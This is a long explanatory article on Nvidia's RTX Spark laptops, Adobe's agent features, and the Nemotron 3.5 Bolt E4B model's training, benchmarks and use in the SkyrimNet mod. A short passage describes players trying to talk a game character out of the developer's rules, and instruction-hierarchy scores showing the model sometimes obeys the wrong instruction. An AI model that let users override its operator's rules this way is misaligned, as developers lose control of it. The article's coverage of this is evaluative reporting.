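Photoshop records recent changes in its History panel, and the user can click an earlier entry to go back. Scripted edits normally appear there too, so an agent's edits probably will as well. By default the panel keeps only 50 steps, so an agent that makes 60 small changes could push the original state off the list. Taking a snapshot first prevents this, but Photoshop discards both the history and the snapshots when the user closes the file. The safest method is to give the agent a copy of the photograph. The user can then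 easily check the agent's work with Quick Compare, new in version 28.0, which shows the edited picture beside the original. Undoing edits in Photoshop does not remove a file the agent has already posted on Slack.

Agents can also control Photoshop from outside through small programs called scripts. Photoshop warns users before it runs a script from an unknown source, but Adobe's release notes list a fix for a bug that had stopped the warning from appearing. Keeping Photoshop up to date is therefore important for people who let agents write and run scripts.

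When Adobe describes outside agents as working "locally", it means they edit files on the PC, but the agent may still use a cloud model. If that model needs the picture as input to choose the next step, the picture leaves the computer. Owners who want to keep a client's unreleased product photos private need a local model that can process images, such as Bolt with its image component.

Memory could be a problem on cheaper machines. Bolt takes 22 GB without that component. If the Remove tool needs close to the 14 GB that Adobe required on other Nvidia hardware, the two won't both fit in 32 GB. The agent would then need a smaller language model or the tool's cloud version.

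### How much faster Photoshop and Premiere are

Adobe and Nvidia have published four main speed claims, but most of them lack the details needed to check them.

| Claim | Compared with | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop and Premiere: up to 2 times faster | Not given | AI, editing, colour and effects in general |
| Premiere: more than 50% quicker turnaround | Not given | Everyday videos in the common H.264 format |
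| Illustrator: up to 30% higher performance | The emulated version | Not given |
| Frame.io: about 5 times faster preparation for search | Not given | Selected work on Adobe's servers |

Adobe first claimed a speedup of up to two times in May, months before the software was ready. Stout reported the same figure on 16 October, when Adobe still planned to release the updates "later this year", so the figure may have started as a target. Without knowing which machine was used for comparison, a buyer can't tell whether the new software doubles the speed on an RTX Spark laptop or the laptop is twice as fast as some older model.

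Nvidia's Premiere figure could also mean either half the export time or 1.5 times the speed. A ten-minute export would take five minutes in the first case and six minutes and 40 seconds in the second. The faster Frame.io processing takes place in Adobe's cloud, so the result doesn't depend on the user's laptop.

Even a real doubling would make a whole editing job less than twice as fast, because only some of the work speeds up:

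overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose an editor spends 40% of the time waiting for effects and exports, and the other 60% watching footage and making decisions. If effects and exports run twice as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast.

The chip had strong graphics results but weak single-core results in Chiappetta's benchmarks. Object Mask and video effects should therefore run well on RTX Spark, while older Photoshop functions that use only one core may be no faster than on a cheaper laptop. Any comparison with an AMD machine should use the latest version of Photoshop on both, because Adobe has also made Photoshop faster on recent AMD processors this year.

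### Frame generation and HDR in ComfyUI

ComfyUI users connect boxes that each do one step, such as loading a model or saving a video. The two functions Nvidia announced in October, RTX Video Frame Generation and RTX Video HDR, add steps after a model has generated a clip. Both were available by 18 November. Walker describes using them to bring a clip to 60 frames per second and prepare it for colour grading, the final adjustment of a film's colours.

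Generating video is slow because the model calculates every frame in detail. Frame generation saves time by adding frames between the finished ones. Frame generation programs usually estimate how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, then draw it at positions in between. Suppose a clip has 20 frames per second, and a ball is 100 pixels from the left edge in one frame and 130 in the next. To reach 60 frames per second, the program adds two frames between them, with the ball at 110 and 120 pixels. It also has to estimate what the ball uncovers as it moves.

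In this example, two thirds of the final frames are estimates. They make the video look smoother, but they can't restore movement that the original frames missed. If the ball had bounced off a wall between two original frames, the new ones would probably show it moving in a straight line from one recorded position to the next. Fast movements and objects that pass in front of each other are also likely to cause visible errors.

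Converting ordinary video to high dynamic range (HDR) allows much brighter highlights and raises the number of levels stored for each colour from the usual 256 to at least 1,024. A white sheet of paper and a lamp may both have the maximum value in an ordinary clip, although the lamp should be far brighter. The conversion model uses the rest of the picture to estimate which is which and brightens the lamp. The result can look convincing, but the model can't recover detail that the original lost in plain white areas. Anything it adds there is invented, which matters less for a generated clip than for a documentary recording.

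### Ray Reconstruction in Blender

Blender's Cycles renderer produces realistic pictures by following rays of light as they bounce around a scene. It sends several rays in random directions for each pixel and averages the results. With few rays, neighbouring pixels give different answers by chance and the picture looks grainy. The grain shrinks only slowly as the number of rays grows:

noise ∝ 1 ÷ √(rays per pixel)

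Halving the grain in a ray-traced image takes four times as many rays. Going from 4 rays per pixel to 64 takes 16 times the work and leaves a quarter of the grain. An artist who moves a lamp has to wait for the picture to clear before judging the new lighting.

Ray Reconstruction shortens the wait with a neural network trained to turn a grainy picture into a clean one. It also uses information that Blender already has, such as the colour and direction of each surface, and can use earlier frames. This helps it tell random grain from a real pattern such as the weave of a cloth.

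Blender 5.3 uses version 4.5 of Nvidia's technology in the viewport, the window where artists work on their scene. Walker calls the preview "near-final-quality". Artists can probably trust it for placing lights and choosing materials, but should check small reflections and fine textures in a full render, where the network fills in less of the image. The feature also needs a recent Nvidia driver. It should also work on other Nvidia graphics cards, although RTX Spark's large memory would help with very big scenes.

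### Broadcast 2.3

Nvidia Broadcast is a free program that improves microphone sound and webcam video during calls and live streams. For example, it can remove fan noise or blur the room behind the speaker. Version 2.3, part of the October announcement, can also apply its effects to recorded video, so users no longer need a different program to remove background noise they notice only after recording.

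Recordings should also allow better results. In a live stream at 30 frames per second, the program has only 33 milliseconds to process each frame. With a recording, it can take longer and can also use later frames, if Nvidia designs the effects to do so.

The update adds profiles for Studio Voice, an effect meant to make an ordinary microphone sound like one in a recording studio. It also lets agents control Broadcast. An agent could, for instance, clean up the sound in a folder of interviews before passing them to Premiere. This saves clicking, but there is a small risk that reconstructing a voice will change a word that was hard to hear, so journalists and researchers should keep the original recordings.

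### Objections from artists and designers

Einarsson (2026) asked in *Can NVIDIA and Adobe work together* whether the two companies could get creative people "to actually like AI". Einarsson's answer in September was that they should be "(cautiously) optimistic" about local agents in Photoshop. One reason for caution is that many artists object to companies training image generators on their work without permission or payment. They also fear that clients will use generated pictures instead of hiring them, and they don't want software to make artistic decisions for them.

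Adobe's answer in November dealt mainly with control. Deepa Subramaniam, who heads product marketing for Creative Cloud, Adobe's subscription package, argued that the new functions leave people more time for the creative decisions that make their work their own. In Adobe's account, users choose what to delegate and can take over at any time. This is a fair description of an agent that adjusts ordinary layers, because the artist can change every setting afterwards. It is less true of a generated picture, because the artist can reject it or ask for another but can't see how the model arrived at a particular shape. Generative Restyle's sliders restore some of that control.

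The argument about editable files also leaves open who is responsible for the result. Devo (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026 showed me the future of Photoshop, Premiere and Illustrator*, asked how people can trust what outside agents produce. A designer who delivers the work to a client will have to check it as carefully as they would check an assistant's work, which uses up some of the time saved.

Adobe has said since 2023 that it trains Firefly on licensed material, such as pictures from its Adobe Stock library, and on works whose copyright has expired. Some contributors still object because they uploaded their pictures before anyone planned to train a generator on them. Photoshop now also offers Gemini, Flux and GPT Image 2, from companies that don't all make the same promise. Artists who care about training data have to check which model is selected before they generate anything.

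Nvidia's main argument is that local models keep work on the PC. This addresses the concern of a photographer who doesn't want to upload a client's pictures, but not that of an illustrator whose drawings were used to train the model. The open models that people run in ComfyUI often come with little information about their training data.

Adobe also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of how someone made or edited a picture, including any use of generative AI. Artists can use the record to show how they worked, but a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is free of AI. According to Adobe's release notes, non-English editions of Photoshop 27.2 to 27.7 could leave the record out.

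## Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B: a small model for spoken conversation and game characters

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B is the smaller of the two Bolt models. Nvidia designed it for voice assistants, robots and game characters, which have to talk with a person and carry out actions in the same conversation. Nvidia made it by further training Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, rather than by shrinking Bolt 74B. It was released on 23 October, the date Rezende had given for the start of the SkyrimNET test.

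Starting from another company's model was a change for Nvidia. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) introduced the previous small model in March, with the same mix of Mamba and attention layers as Nvidia's larger models. According to PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* (2026), Nvidia made that model by cutting down its own 9-billion-parameter model.

### What a game character needs from a model

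People will wait several minutes for an agent to repair a program if the repair works, but a player who greets an innkeeper in a game won't wait that long for a reply. In ordinary conversation people usually reply within a fraction of a second, and a silence of several seconds feels like a fault. Spoken replies should also be short, because listening takes longer than skimming. The headings and bullet points that a coding agent uses are useless when read aloud.

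The model also has to share the computer with the game, which needs most of the graphics processor and much of its memory. A character that speaks also needs a program to produce its voice. Bolt 74B would leave little room for either on a 32 GB laptop.

The hardest requirement is acting at the right time. If a player asks the innkeeper what a room costs, the model should reply with the price. If the player then says "I'll take it", the model should call a tool that moves the gold and unlocks the door. Calling the tool too early takes money the player hasn't agreed to pay, and if the model only talks, the innkeeper may promise a key that doesn't exist in the game.

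NVIDIA (2026) based its requirements on conversations with customers. The model should combine speech and actions correctly, keep to its persona and rules, and base what it says on the current state of the game or application, even when a long conversation contains a lot of irrelevant material. Nvidia acknowledges that many large models can do all this, but argues for a small one because of memory, delay, cost and privacy.

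### Training by trial and reward

Nvidia's technical paper, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), describes the training. Google had already taught Gemma to hold a conversation, and Nvidia added only reinforcement learning. A round of such training usually goes like this:

1. The training program gives the model a prompt, for example a conversation and a list of tools, and has it write several answers. Nvidia used eight per prompt.
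2. It scores each answer. For many tasks a simple program can do this, by checking whether the answer calls the right tool or has the required format. For open conversation, a second language model acts as the judge.
3. It compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers call the right tool and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so those two are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. If all eight had succeeded, the scores would not differ, so the model would have nothing to learn from them. This is presumably why Nvidia checked in advance how well the model scored on each set of tasks.

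The tasks covered calling tools in conversation, writing the calls in the correct format, following instructions and formatting answers. One set covered conflicting instructions. For example, a game's developer might tell the model never to reveal where the treasure is, and the player might then order the model to reveal it. The model received a reward for following the developer's instruction.

Bolt E4B can write out its reasoning before it answers or answer immediately. Reasoning usually improves the answer but makes the user wait. Nvidia trained the model on every sample in both modes and used twice as many samples without reasoning as with it in each batch, because a character or voice assistant will often have to answer without reasoning first.

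The model's reasoning and answers both grew longer during training. To counter this, Nvidia took points off answers in the conversation tasks that were long compared with others in the same group. In the remaining tasks, it began counting answers that hit the length limit, which was 4,096 tokens with reasoning and 1,024 without. The training program had previously ignored these unfinished answers. An answer that breaks off before the tool call will normally fail, so counting unfinished answers encouraged shorter ones.

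Strict limits can also cut off reasoning the model needs. Nvidia's engineers found that alternately tightening and loosening the limits improved accuracy while keeping the answers short.

### Why Nvidia dropped supervised fine-tuning

Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce finished examples. Nvidia tried this too, and it helped the model perform better in conversations with several tool calls after fewer steps of reinforcement learning.

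But its conversation became worse and wordier. The examples came from various other models, and a model that learns to copy an answer token by token picks up its style along with its content. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model has written itself, so it should change the model's style less. To keep Gemma's conversational qualities, Nvidia left out the supervised stage.

That choice is reasonable for an innkeeper but more debatable for an assistant that has to change a flight booking. The benchmark results suggest that Bolt E4B is still weak at such long tasks.

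### Speech first, then the tool call

A chat template is the set of rules that arranges a conversation into one sequence of tokens for the model. Nvidia changed Gemma's template so that when a message contains both words and tool calls, the words come first.

If a driver asks a car's assistant to find a charging station, the model can write "Let me see what's nearby" and then call the map. An application that passes text to the speech program as it arrives can start speaking while the search runs, so the driver can tell that the car has registered the request. The disadvantage is that the model has to write this opening before it has the search result, so anything beyond "I'll check", such as "I've found one", may turn out to be wrong.

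Developers can also switch on a conversational mode, which makes replies shorter and leaves out most formatting. The mode adds an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. Nvidia used a benchmark to choose the wording, but developers could write a similar instruction for Gemma or any other model.

Reasoning has its own setting, which an application can turn on or off for each request. In Nvidia's packaged server version, the application can also limit the number of reasoning tokens. A home assistant could turn on the lights at once with reasoning off, but take a few seconds to plan a week of meals with it on.

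### What "4GB" measures

The model's full name is Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB, but the download is 6.18 GB. The 4 GB is Nvidia's target for memory use on the graphics processor. PyTorchKR reports that Nvidia measured memory use between 3.1 and 5.0 GB, so a 4 GB graphics card could run out of memory in the more demanding cases.

The file can be larger than the memory it needs because of Gemma's design. The model has 8 billion parameters, but only 4 billion are "effective" (the E in E4B). Most of the others are in large lookup tables. The program needs only a few rows from these tables for each token, so it can keep the tables in the PC's main memory and leave the graphics card's memory for the parameters it uses for every token.

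This trick saves less on RTX Spark, where both processors share the same memory. If the runtime loads the whole file, the model takes up more than 6 GB of that memory, plus space for the conversation. The runtime may be able to leave part of the tables on the drive. One of Nvidia's demonstrations suggests this, because it runs Bolt E4B and a second model on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots with 8 GB of shared memory. The difference hardly matters on a laptop with 32 GB.

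The optional drafter for speculative decoding adds 360 million parameters, which take up about 0.7 GB of graphics memory at 16 bits each.

To get the model down to this size, Nvidia stored most of its weights in about 4 bits each. It didn't have to retrain the model for this, as it did for the 2-bit version of Bolt 74B. Instead it used an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most. The engineers ran about a million tokens through the model and noted how large the inputs to each weight typically were. An error of 0.01 in a weight changes the result by 0.1 if the input is 10, but only by 0.001 if the input is 0.1. The rounding program can therefore choose its values to minimise a weighted error:

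total error = sum of importance × (original weight − rounded weight)²

The million tokens came from the model's own answers during reinforcement learning, so they resembled the work it would later do. Across 21 benchmarks, the scores in Nvidia's paper average 63.9 for the 16-bit model, 61.0 for a plain 4-bit version and 63.6 for the calibrated one, so calibration recovered nearly all of the loss. However, the benchmarks test many of the same skills as the training tasks, so calibration may help less with unrelated work.

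Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF* offers other 4-bit files. Nvidia's scores don't automatically apply to them, because Unsloth uses its own mixture of precisions.

### Results on 21 benchmarks

Nvidia compared Bolt E4B with Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and its own Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. At 16-bit precision, Bolt scored highest on 15 of the 21 benchmarks. At 4-bit precision, which most people will use, Bolt led on 11, Qwen on eight, Gemma on two and Nemotron 3 Nano on none.

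The table shows about half of the benchmarks, with the 16-bit scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Bolt E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Best at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHEval | Obeying the developer when the user disagrees | 84.8 | 67.0 | 60.6 | Bolt |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 63.8 | 42.8 | 58.9 | Qwen |
| MultiChallenge | Consistency over several turns | 53.1 | 42.1 | 51.8 | Bolt |
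| RoleMRC | Keeping to a role | 80.6 | 74.6 | 65.8 | Bolt |
| EQ-Bench v3 | Emotional understanding in role-play | 39.4 | 41.2 | 32.9 | Gemma |
| When2Call-MT | Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse | 63.4 | 62.9 | 37.9 | Gemma |
| RelyToolBench | Coping with failed or misleading tools | 63.2 | 61.6 | 43.4 | Bolt |
| ToolSandbox | Using tools while conditions change | 68.8 | 65.4 | 69.5 | Qwen |
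| Tau2-Bench | Completing customer-service tasks | 55.1 | 38.5 | 75.1 | Qwen |
| RULER | Finding information in 64,000 tokens | 87.0 | 86.6 | 95.2 | Qwen |

Bolt's largest gains over Gemma are in following instructions, which Nvidia trained directly. The IHEval result is useful for games, where players enjoy trying to talk a character out of its role. Even so, Bolt followed the wrong instruction in about 15% of the conflicts between instructions.

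Bolt's clearest weakness is on Tau2-Bench, in which the model helps a simulated customer through a multi-step task while following the company's rules. Bolt scored much higher than Gemma but 20 points lower than Qwen. At 4 bits the gap was nine points, mainly because Qwen's score dropped. PyTorchKR sensibly advises developers doing this kind of work to try both models on their own tasks before choosing. Bolt didn't lead on any of the four tool-use benchmarks at 4 bits, although Nvidia lists tool use first among the model's features.

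These scores are mostly from tests with reasoning switched on. Without it, Bolt led or tied for the lead on 14 of the 21 benchmarks at 16 bits, but some scores fell sharply:

| Benchmark | Bolt, reasoning on | Bolt, reasoning off | Gemma, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHEval | 84.8 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 34.3 |
| When2Call-MT | 63.4 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| Tau2-Bench | 55.1 | 34.3 | 26.0 | 73.5 |

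A game character that has to reply quickly will often run in this mode. In it, the model follows the wrong instruction in a third of IHEval's conflicts and chooses the right response only half the time on When2Call-MT, where the additional training left it slightly worse than Gemma. Developers who need fast replies should therefore restrict what a character can do by itself.

### How much the scores can prove

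Two of the benchmarks are Nvidia's own and not yet public. One, When2Call-MT, extends an existing test to longer conversations. The other tests brevity by comparing the length of each answer with that of a human-written one, and a language model checks that the shorter answers are still good.

Nvidia changed at least seven others. It translated SysBench into English, used only the English half of InverseIFEval, and limited LongBench v2 to texts that fit in the model's 64,000-token context. It also wrote its own test program for GaRAGe, which tests whether answers are based on the supplied evidence, because there was no public one. Nvidia discloses these changes, and most have an obvious reason. At 16 bits, Bolt led on eight of the nine private or altered benchmarks but only seven of the other twelve. The results on those twelve are safer to compare with other companies' tables.

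The training material also includes sets named after SysBench and InverseIFEval. These sets may contain similar tasks rather than the test questions themselves, but a good score on either benchmark is still weaker evidence that the model can handle new tasks. Bolt's lead on SysBench was tiny, and at 4 bits it scored below Qwen.

Another language model acted as judge in 12 of the 21 benchmarks and simulated the user in two more. Nvidia repeated each test between two and 16 times to keep chance variation to one or two points, but larger unexplained differences remain. In Nvidia's version of RoleBench, a judge compares each answer with one from Gemma, so Gemma itself should win about half the time. The 16-bit version did, but the 4-bit version won 60.5%. Compression shouldn't make a model better at role-play, so something else in the set-up probably differed. A lead of a few points in one test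 therefore means little.

The pattern across the tests is more convincing. Bolt averages about six points more than Gemma and Qwen at both precisions, and follows instructions better than either in most tests. NVIDIA also claims that Bolt's average quality is about 40% higher than Nemotron 3 Nano's. Its average 16-bit score is 43% higher, so the claim holds for these benchmarks.

### Languages, sound and pictures

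Nvidia used only English text to train the model further, which could have damaged Gemma's other abilities. Translation quality barely changed in tests with dozens of languages. On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 12 languages, the average score fell by 1.5 points with the model's reasoning turned on and 1.2 points with it off. PyTorchKR points out that Nvidia didn't measure conversation or tool use in Korean. A studio that wants characters to speak Korean would have to test both itself.

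Like Gemma, Bolt accepts up to 30 seconds of recorded speech at a time, but it needs a separate program to speak its answers. On VoiceBench, a test with spoken questions, it scored 80.3 against Gemma's 78.2. It also scored higher on a test of spoken conversations with several turns, with 25.2 against 19.0. But almost a quarter of the users' turns in that second test were longer than 30 seconds, so neither model received them in full.

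Vision declined more, though Nvidia describes the drop as slight on most benchmarks. It attributes the drop to text-only training, which left the image-reading component mismatched with the rest of the model. But on OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents, the error doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Gemma would be a better choice for an assistant that reads scanned letters, and Qwen did better still.

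### "Up to 80% fewer tokens"

NVIDIA advertises that Bolt writes up to about 80% fewer tokens than comparable models. That figure comes from a comparison with Qwen3.5 4B in reasoning mode, which averages 3,604 tokens per answer according to PyTorchKR. Bolt writes only 14% fewer tokens than Gemma, the model it replaces.

The claim is accurate but flattering, because it compares Bolt with a model that reasons at great length. An 80% reduction from Qwen's 3,604 tokens leaves about 720. At the 124 tokens per second that Nvidia measured on RTX Spark, Bolt would need almost six seconds to write them, and the user would presumably spend most of that time waiting for the reasoning to finish. Qwen would need 29 seconds at the same speed. Bolt's shorter reasoning is an advantage, but six seconds is still too long for casual conversation.

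### The wait before the first word

Nvidia measured time to first token on an RTX 5090 graphics card, using a prompt of about 3,000 tokens and an answer of about 50. These lengths are realistic for a game character, whose prompt might contain its backstory, the current state of the game and the latest conversation.

Nvidia gives exact delays only for two cloud models, 2.4 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.0 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The local models appear as points on a chart. A rough calculation shows what to expect from them. Processing a token takes about two operations per effective parameter:

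3,000 tokens × 4 billion parameters × 2 = 24 trillion operations

A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion useful operations per second would finish in about a quarter of a second. An RTX 5090 has three and a half times as many graphics cores as the best RTX Spark, so the laptop will be slower than Nvidia's chart suggests. The delay is shorter if the program keeps the KV cache from the previous turn and processes only the new text.

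The same chart shows quality as an average over six benchmarks. Bolt's 4-bit scores in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* average 70.2, compared with 77.1 for Gemini and 76.2 for Claude, which is impressive for such a small model. But Bolt earned those scores with reasoning switched on, so its first token is the start of its reasoning, not the first word the user hears. With reasoning off, the 16-bit model's average on the six tests drops from 69.7 to 64.0. A developer therefore can't have the best quality and the shortest delay together, though the chart might suggest otherwise. The six benchmarks don't include Tau2-Bench, Bolt's worst result against Qwen.

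### What the DFlash drafter adds

Bolt E4B's drafter uses a design called DFlash, which proposes seven tokens in a single step. The drafter has only five layers, but it receives intermediate results from five layers of the main model, so it doesn't have to process the conversation from scratch. Nvidia trained the drafter on 3.79 million conversations with answers generated by Bolt, to make its proposed tokens resemble Bolt's output.

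For Bolt 74B, Nvidia preferred LiLiCorr, which adds a step to DFlash. LiLiCorr would also have produced about 5% more tokens per pass on E4B. But each pass of a small model is so short that the extra step takes about as much time as it saves, so DFlash alone was about as fast.

Nvidia measured its headline speed-up of 2.74 times on an RTX PRO 6000, a large workstation card, running the 16-bit model for a single user with reasoning on. The table also lists Nvidia's other measurements.

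| Version and mode | Hardware | Compared with | Comparison (tokens/s) | Bolt with DFlash (tokens/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, reasoning on | RTX PRO 6000 | Bolt without a drafter | 124.7 | 341.2 | 2.74 |
| 16-bit, reasoning off | RTX PRO 6000 | Bolt without a drafter | 126.5 | 302.0 | 2.39 |
| 16-bit, reasoning on | DGX Spark | Bolt without a drafter | 20.1 | 71.6 | 3.56 |
| 16-bit, reasoning off | DGX Spark | Bolt without a drafter | 20.1 | 62.5 | 3.11 |
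| 4-bit, programming | RTX 5070 | Gemma with its own drafter | 225.9 | 272.6 | 1.21 |
| 4-bit, programming | RTX Spark | Gemma with its own drafter | 118.4 | 124.4 | 1.05 |

The drafter helps most on DGX Spark, a close relative of RTX Spark, because checking a few extra tokens adds little time when memory is slow. With reasoning on, each pass produced about 3.8 tokens, and speed rose by nearly the same factor.

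But Google also supplies a drafter for Gemma, so Bolt was only 5% faster on an RTX Spark laptop, and that was on programming prompts, which suit drafters best. Drafts also become less accurate in long conversations. In one of Nvidia's tests, the number of tokens per pass fell from about 3.9 to 3.4 with prompts of 32,000 tokens.

Speech alone doesn't need this speed. A person speaks about two or three words per second, and 124 tokens per second is more than 90 words. The speed matters for unspoken output such as reasoning and tool calls, and it frees the graphics processor for the game sooner. The drafter doesn't shorten the wait for the first token, which changed by less than 100 milliseconds in Nvidia's tests.

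### The blacksmith and the robot

Nvidia writes that benchmarks usually test one ability at a time and can't show how the abilities work together, so it also tried the model in live conversations as a game character, a voice assistant and a chatbot. The testers checked whether the model stayed coherent, adapted when the user's wishes changed, and recovered from its own mistakes or tool failures.

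In one of the recorded examples, Bolt plays a blacksmith who sells equipment. When a player pays for an item, the model checks that the payment is correct, then uses the game's tools to look up the recipe, collect the ingredients, make the item and hand it over. A fixed script could do all this, but the model lets the player ask in any words, haggle, or change the order halfway through.

The example requires at least four tool calls in the right order. If the model got each one right 95% of the time, it would complete 81% of sales (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). A careful developer would leave the payment check to the game's code, which could withhold the sword until the gold has arrived. Otherwise a player might get a free sword by claiming to have paid.

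In the other example, a small desktop robot called Reachy Mini runs on the 8 GB Jetson computer. A separate Nvidia model, Cosmos 3 Edge, interprets the robot's surroundings and passes a description to Bolt, so the robot doesn't rely on Bolt's weakened vision. Bolt then chooses movements from a library and writes the spoken reply.

Nvidia calls these tests qualitative and published short recordings without success rates or response times. The recordings show that Bolt can run a shop or a robot, but a player who spends an evening with the blacksmith will encounter situations that short clips can't cover.

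## The Skyrim test: AI characters through the SkyrimNET mod

Nvidia planned to test its small model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, in SkyrimNET from 23 October, according to Rezende's account of the October announcement. This was a harder trial than the staged sale at a forge, and it did not include the larger Bolt 74B. SkyrimNET, which its makers spell SkyrimNet, is a player-made modification (mod) for The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim, Bethesda's 2011 fantasy role-playing game. It lets players talk freely with the game's characters by voice or keyboard.

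### Who makes the mod, and what became of the test

SkyrimNet's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the mod as a free hobby project led by a developer called Min, with a small team of volunteers. Nvidia's announced contribution was the model. Neither Rezende nor the mod's makers mention any role for Bethesda. The mod doesn't need Bethesda's involvement because it loads through the Skyrim Script Extender, another fan-made program.

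No results from the test appear to have been published by early December 2026. Nvidia released the model on 23 October, so anyone could then try connecting it to the mod. Five days later, Rastogi opened an update on RTX Spark with a list of news that included the action game *Phantom Blade Zero* and better lighting for Minecraft, but not Skyrim. Players may have tested Bolt without writing about it. Until someone publishes results, the way the mod works is the best guide to how Bolt would perform.

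### How the game becomes text

A language model has no direct access to the game, so the mod has to describe it in words. SkyrimNet is a DLL, a library of code that Windows loads into the game's process. This lets it read the state of the game from memory. Small functions called decorators look up facts and turn them into text. SkyrimNet's *beta5 release* (2025) added decorators that check whether a character is indoors, follows the player, belongs to a certain faction or knows a certain spell. A template then arranges the results into a prompt.

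The template determines what information a character has about its surroundings. Until April 2026, a mistake in one template left the weather out of the dialogue prompts, so two characters talking in a blizzard had no information about the snow.

The mod also limits what each character can know. A character downstairs shouldn't react to a conversation on the floor above, and a whispered plan should stay private unless someone could have overheard it. Players can add facts about the world and choose who knows them. In an example from SkyrimNet's April release notes (2026), only the Stormcloaks, the rebels in Skyrim's civil war, know about their war plan.

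The mod runs inside the game, but the AI it uses can run in the cloud. According to the set-up guide, players need a key to OpenRouter, which passes requests to cloud models, or to another service that accepts OpenAI's request format. Local servers such as llama.cpp's also accept that format, so a player should be able to use Bolt instead.

### What a character remembers

SkyrimNet has a language model write memories from each character's point of view, so a shopkeeper and a thief remember the same robbery differently. These memories accumulate over a long game. If a character had 5,000 memories of 50 tokens each, they would total 250,000 tokens, about four times what fits in Bolt E4B's context. The mod therefore has to select a few for each reply.

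It does this with embeddings. A small separate model turns each memory, and the current conversation, into a list of numbers called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Programs usually compare two vectors, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a player's question about a sword becomes (3, 4), and a memory of selling that sword becomes (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. A memory of a rainy day, with the vector (4, −3), scores zero, so the mod leaves it out.

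Characters also forget minor events sooner than major ones. Since April, the mod has given more weight to a memory's relevance and less to how recent it is. That suits a shopkeeper, who should remember a customer's unpaid debt better than this morning's small talk.

### From a spoken question to a healing potion

Lucan Valerius runs the general store in the village of Riverwood. Suppose an injured player walks in and asks aloud for something to treat a wound. With the April version's default settings, the exchange would go roughly like this:

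1. Whisper, a speech recognition model that can run on the player's PC, turns the question into text.
2. A fast language model decides who should answer. Lucan's sister Camilla may be in the shop as well, so this isn't always obvious.
3. The mod builds the prompt. It includes Lucan's written biography, the place, recent events he has witnessed and any memories that match the question. If the player has just traded with him, he also knows what changed hands and for how much gold.
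4. The dialogue model receives the prompt with a list of broad categories of action. It writes "That looks nasty. Here, take this." It also picks a category, such as handing over items, and states an intent: to give the player a healing potion.
5. A text-to-speech program starts on the first sentence while the model is still writing, and the mod moves Lucan's face to match.
6. A second request goes to a model that sees Lucan's intent and the specific actions in the chosen category. It selects the action and the item, and a script in the game moves the potion to the player.
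7. The mod records the exchange as an event, which may later become one of Lucan's memories.

If Lucan only talks, the mod skips the sixth step. Previously it made a second request after every reply to check whether the character should do something, which took extra time and tokens.

Showing the dialogue model only broad categories also reduces a problem the developers had seen in an earlier mod, MinAI. The actions listed in that mod's prompt influenced what characters tried to do, and the developers nicknamed the result the "horny llama".

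SkyrimNet recommends its new default method to everyone except users of small local models that struggle to write dialogue and choose actions at the same time. Bolt E4B is a small local model, but Nvidia trained it to do both at once. A Skyrim test would be most useful for showing whether Bolt E4B can handle the default method or needs the older one.

Bolt would also replace much larger models. In April the defaults were DeepSeek v3.2 for dialogue, Qwen 3 235B for memories and character profiles, and Llama 3.3 70B for the GameMaster, another of the mod's AI functions. A player could use Bolt for dialogue alone and keep the other two, but the mod would still send much of what happened in the game to the cloud.

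Running everything locally wouldn't save much money either. The mod's makers estimate that one dollar often pays for hours of AI in the game. Even at a dollar for every three hours, 300 hours of Skyrim would cost only $100, while the cheapest RTX Spark laptops cost about $2,600. Shorter delays and the ability to play offline are better reasons to use a local model.

### Quests are still mostly handwritten

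According to Rezende, one aim of SkyrimNet is to generate missions that fit the situation. The mod's overview lists automatic quests under future plans, though part of the overview predates the 2026 releases. SourcePulse's *SkyrimNet-GamePlugin*, a summary of the mod's code page, also describes free conversation as separate from the game's own quest dialogue, with full integration still to come.

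In the original game, thieves have stolen a golden claw from Lucan's shop, and the player starts and finishes the quest to recover it by choosing lines from a menu. With SkyrimNet, a player could tell Lucan they had found the claw and receive heartfelt thanks, but the quest would remain unfinished. The model's dialogue can't complete the quest by itself, but other modders can add actions, so someone could build the missing connection for a particular quest.

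### How long Lucan takes to answer

Nobody has published timings for this sequence on RTX Spark, so the table gives estimates of the wait until Lucan's first word. They assume that Bolt's reasoning is switched off and every model runs on the laptop.

| Stage | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the question into text | 0.3 | Estimate |
| Decide who answers | 0.1 | Calculated for a 500-token prompt |
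| Find memories and build the prompt | 0.05 | Estimate |
| Process a 3,000-token prompt | 0.25 | Calculated, assuming 100 trillion useful operations per second |
| Write a first sentence of 15 tokens | 0.12 | Calculated from Nvidia's measured speed of 124 tokens per second |
| Produce the first speech | 0.3 | Estimate |
| **Total** | **1.1** | |

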